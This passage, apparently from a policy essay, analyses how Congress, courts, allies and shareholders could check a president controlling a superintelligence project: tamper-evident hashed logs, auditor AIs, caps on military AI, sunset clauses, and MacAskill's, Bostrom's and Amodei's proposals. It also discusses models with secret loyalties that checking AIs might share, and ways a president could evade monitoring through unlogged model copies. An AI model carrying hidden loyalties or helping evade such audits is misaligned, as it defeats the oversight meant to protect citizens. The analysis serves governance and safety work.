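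The checker could still miss a plot made up of small steps that each look innocent. Fisher also suggests that, to protect trade secrets, AI auditors of private developers should forget what they have read if they find nothing wrong. Such an auditor would be even worse at noticing a pattern that developed over several months.

Congress may not be able to afford as much computing power as the executive, and it may not need it. Congress spends about $7 billion a year on the whole legislative branch, and a superintelligence project could cost hundreds of times as much. But checking a decision usually takes less work than making it, so a smaller system might be enough. It matters more that Congress gets the model from someone other than the executive and owns the computers, because the CIA has searched computers it lent to Senate investigators.

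Fisher would let Congress respond to an abuse by quickly suspending payments for the executive's computing. But under the Constitution, Congress can't stop payments by a committee vote, and *Bowsher* prevents it from giving the job to its own auditor. Congress could instead approve the money for only a few weeks at a time, so that payments would end unless it renewed them. This would work better against a project that rents its computers than against one that owns them, because a government data centre with its own power supply could run for some time without paying anyone.

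Giving Congress and the courts their own experts would be cheaper. Forethought recommends that Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost only about $20 million a year, and protect national-security whistleblowers who talk to legislators. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside experts with security clearances, and Congress could give judges in AI cases a similar panel. A president could refuse to grant new clearances, so Congress should write the experts' access into the law.

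### Records the executive cannot rewrite

Forethought also proposes that agencies log everything they do with AI and that the law treat those logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. This would reverse the common contract terms under which AI companies keep no record of government use.

Legal protection alone is a weak safeguard for records. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and federal prosecutors charged nobody for it. A better system would make any tampering obvious to outsiders without showing them the secrets.

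1. After each AI action, the system writes an entry in the log.
2. It computes a "hash" of the entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the entry.
3. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash.
4. Once an hour, the system sends the latest hash to Congress, a court and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress.

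The three outsiders learn nothing about what the AI did. But if a judge later orders the executive to produce the log, the outsiders can tell whether anyone has changed it. They could also hold encrypted copies of the log, in case someone deletes the original.

Davidson and colleagues suggest the same technique for the models themselves. Developers would compute the hash of a model's weights right after training and store it in several safe places. Testers could then confirm that the army was using the model they had examined.

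Hashes can't reveal activity that nobody logged, and a president could run a second copy of the model on unmonitored computers. Auditors could look for this copy by comparing the logs with the project's chips and electricity use, but they would need access to the buildings. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general as the auditor, but inspectors general work inside the executive. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors. A president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office. Forethought proposes strengthening that office's ability to audit national-security AI, though the CIA has long resisted the office's audits.

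### How much force may one person command?

Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In the United States, the president commands all the armed forces, so the limit would have to apply to the officers who pass on the president's orders. If 20 officers each controlled 5 per cent of the army's robots, at least one would probably refuse an unlawful order, even if each were quite likely to obey.

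But a president might not need all 20. If Davidson is right that 10 per cent of the systems could be enough while the others do nothing, two willing officers would be enough, and the president would almost certainly find them. A cap on each officer's force therefore protects the country only if some of the others are ready to defend the legislature. The president could also replace officers who seemed likely to refuse.

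Congress has more control over what the armed forces buy. It could refuse to pay for weapons that work inside the United States without a human crew, or require geofencing, which is software that disables a weapon within a set area. The executive's engineers could remove the software, so it would be safer to require a key from someone outside the executive for any change. Forethought admits that rules like these may slow the adoption of AI, which matters because a democracy also has to defend itself against foreign enemies. It prefers safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly.

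### Powers that run out

The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, because the founders feared a permanent army that answered only to the executive. Forethought lists a similar limit, "sunset clauses", among the features a government AI project should have. Under a sunset clause, a law ends on a set date unless Congress renews it.

An expiry date gives Congress power because the president can't veto a lapse. In March 2020 several of the FBI's surveillance powers lapsed because the House and Senate never agreed on a final bill to renew them. By contrast, the 2001 law that authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks had no end date, and presidents of both parties relied on it for more than two decades.

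Two years may be too long to let an AI project's powers run before they expire. At the rate METR has recently measured, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 100-fold in two years, but only about threefold in six months. Congress would also have to make sure that the project's powers expired while the limits on the president stayed in force. Legislators often put an end date on a whole bill as a compromise, which here would end the limits too. And a president could keep the machines running after the law lapsed, unless the chips needed a new key to keep working.

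### One project or several?

All these devices are harder to use if the executive is the only source of advanced AI and of people who understand it, so who runs the project may matter more than its internal rules. The table compares four possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who outside the executive would have power? | Who might gain too much power? | How could a president resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Companies and their staff, who can sue, testify or refuse | The head of a company far ahead of the rest | Threaten the companies, or seize them |
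| One national project | Only those whom the founding law protects | The president or the head of the project | Dismiss them or ignore the law |
| A coalition of democracies | Allied governments | The American executive, in ordinary decisions | Leave the treaty and take the data centres in the US |
| A company with shareholders worldwide | Investors and countries that host data centres | Owners of shares with extra votes | Seize the company's American assets |

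Supporters of a single Western project have good arguments. Companies wouldn't race one another, more money could go into safety, and it might be easier to keep out spies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could decide when to pause without worrying that a less careful competitor would overtake it.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these benefits but would avoid a single project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project couldn't reliably check them itself, because the AI doing the checking might have the same hidden loyalty. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems. The government and the army would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect every system they used.

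Fisher suggests having several independently built AIs audit one another, so that a secret loyalty would stay hidden only if all of them missed it. The first audits would have to happen while people still do much of the work of building AI, because otherwise nobody would have a trustworthy system to start with.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a private company that reached superintelligence first could end up with more power than any government. Its chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought leans towards elected governments, which have more experience of holding political power. It also expects the state to step in before a company gets that far, which could lead to a hastily designed government project.

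That last point weakens the case for private companies as a check on the president, since an executive strong enough to stop a dangerous company is also strong enough to take it over. Rivalry can also make companies easier to pressure. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Forethought proposes a coalition of AI researchers at different companies who would individually pledge not to work on certain uses, so that a president couldn't get around one company's refusal by switching to another.

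Several companies still look better for the other branches than one national project. Congress could buy its AI from a company that the president didn't control, and courts would have plaintiffs and independent experts. If a central project went ahead, Davidson and colleagues would let several organisations adapt its models and sell access to them. Congress could then choose among sellers, though every version might inherit any hidden loyalty in the original model.

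### A coalition of democracies

The philosopher William MacAskill would give the veto to other countries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. He suggests as founders the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

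The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. To pass one, the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree. It would also need nearly 15 percentage points more of the vote, which is almost exactly the combined share of those eight founders.

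The first of these limits could fail, depending on how the treaty counts shares. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States would then reach two thirds on its own, and only the rule about founders would restrain it.

MacAskill's physical safeguards matter more against a president who resists. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt it. He includes these measures specifically to stop the United States from taking over.

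This arrangement puts more beyond a president's reach than any other here, but it gives the power to foreign governments and almost none to Congress or the American courts. Unlike a majority of the US Senate, a British prime minister could switch off a data centre in Texas, at least until American troops disconnected the switch. One nervous ally could also stop the whole project by mistake.

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way. MacAskill worries about bureaucracy and leaks, and says he is almost certainly wrong about many of the specifics of his plan.

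### Shareholders as a check

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on property rights. One or more companies would develop the AI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide, perhaps including rivals such as China, could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, which would keep some of their data centres abroad.

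The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks property law may hold up better under pressure than new institutions created for the purpose. Many powerful people would lose money if a president seized the company, so they would have a personal reason to resist. This is close to Levinson's explanation of why institutions last. As a last resort, foreign governments could take over the data centres on their own territory.

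Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a national project, which would leave out the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. He puts a national project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

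Those figures describe ownership of the company, which may be very different from control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the company in special shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 per cent. Bostrom would prefer to spread the votes widely, but the basic model does not guarantee this.

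A government promise not to nationalise an AI company might not hold. Truman seized steel mills from companies with strong property rights, and the owners got them back only because he obeyed the Supreme Court. If the promise were written into law, a later Congress could repeal it. A president could also dictate how the company used its AI without taking ownership of it.

### Does Amodei's plan add a check?

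On 30 November 2026 the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a plan for regulating the leading AI companies. It lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Under the plan, the government could block a company from releasing, training or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

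Amodei saw the danger of giving officials this blocking power, and he wants "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the power despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts the companies even less to judge their own risks.

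The blocking agency would almost certainly be part of the executive branch. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three serious bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. That power would begin almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. A president could therefore have the strongest new power long before most of the other measures were in place.

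However, the fair comparison is with current practice, in which the administration already decides informally who may release a model and when. Hashim and colleagues say that one of the other bills, which would require a licence for each advanced model, would in effect write this approach into law. A law with published standards would at least give a company something to cite in court if it thought a refusal was political. The law could also require the secretary to tell Congress about every order and to get a court's approval for any that lasted more than a few weeks.

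Companies have proposed weaker versions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would include an outside evaluator that couldn't block a model. A president would gain less from that scheme, but each company would still make the final decisions about its own products.

Some parts of Amodei's plan would give people outside the federal executive more power. Its evaluators, who would have nearly the same access as employees, could become expert witnesses for Congress, especially if they worked for independent organisations. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that people harmed by AI should still be able to sue. This would leave some power with state legislatures and juries, which the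 president does not control.

The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Two months would be long enough to hold an emergency hearing or get a preliminary court order, but not to pass most laws.

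All this concerns private companies. If the government ran the project itself, the regulator and the people it regulated would both work for the president, and states generally can't regulate federal operations. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after critics complained that the commission was too lenient. Amodei's plan would probably give the executive more power over companies, under better legal limits than exist today. It would do little to restrain a government-run project unless Congress extended it to cover one and had the evaluators work for someone other than the president.

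The president could also veto any such law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to rule out heavy regulation but leave room for a lighter bill. Forethought thinks such provisions could go into the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. It also wants someone to draft a full plan for a government project that divides power carefully, because officials will probably set up a project during a crisis and use whatever plan they already have.
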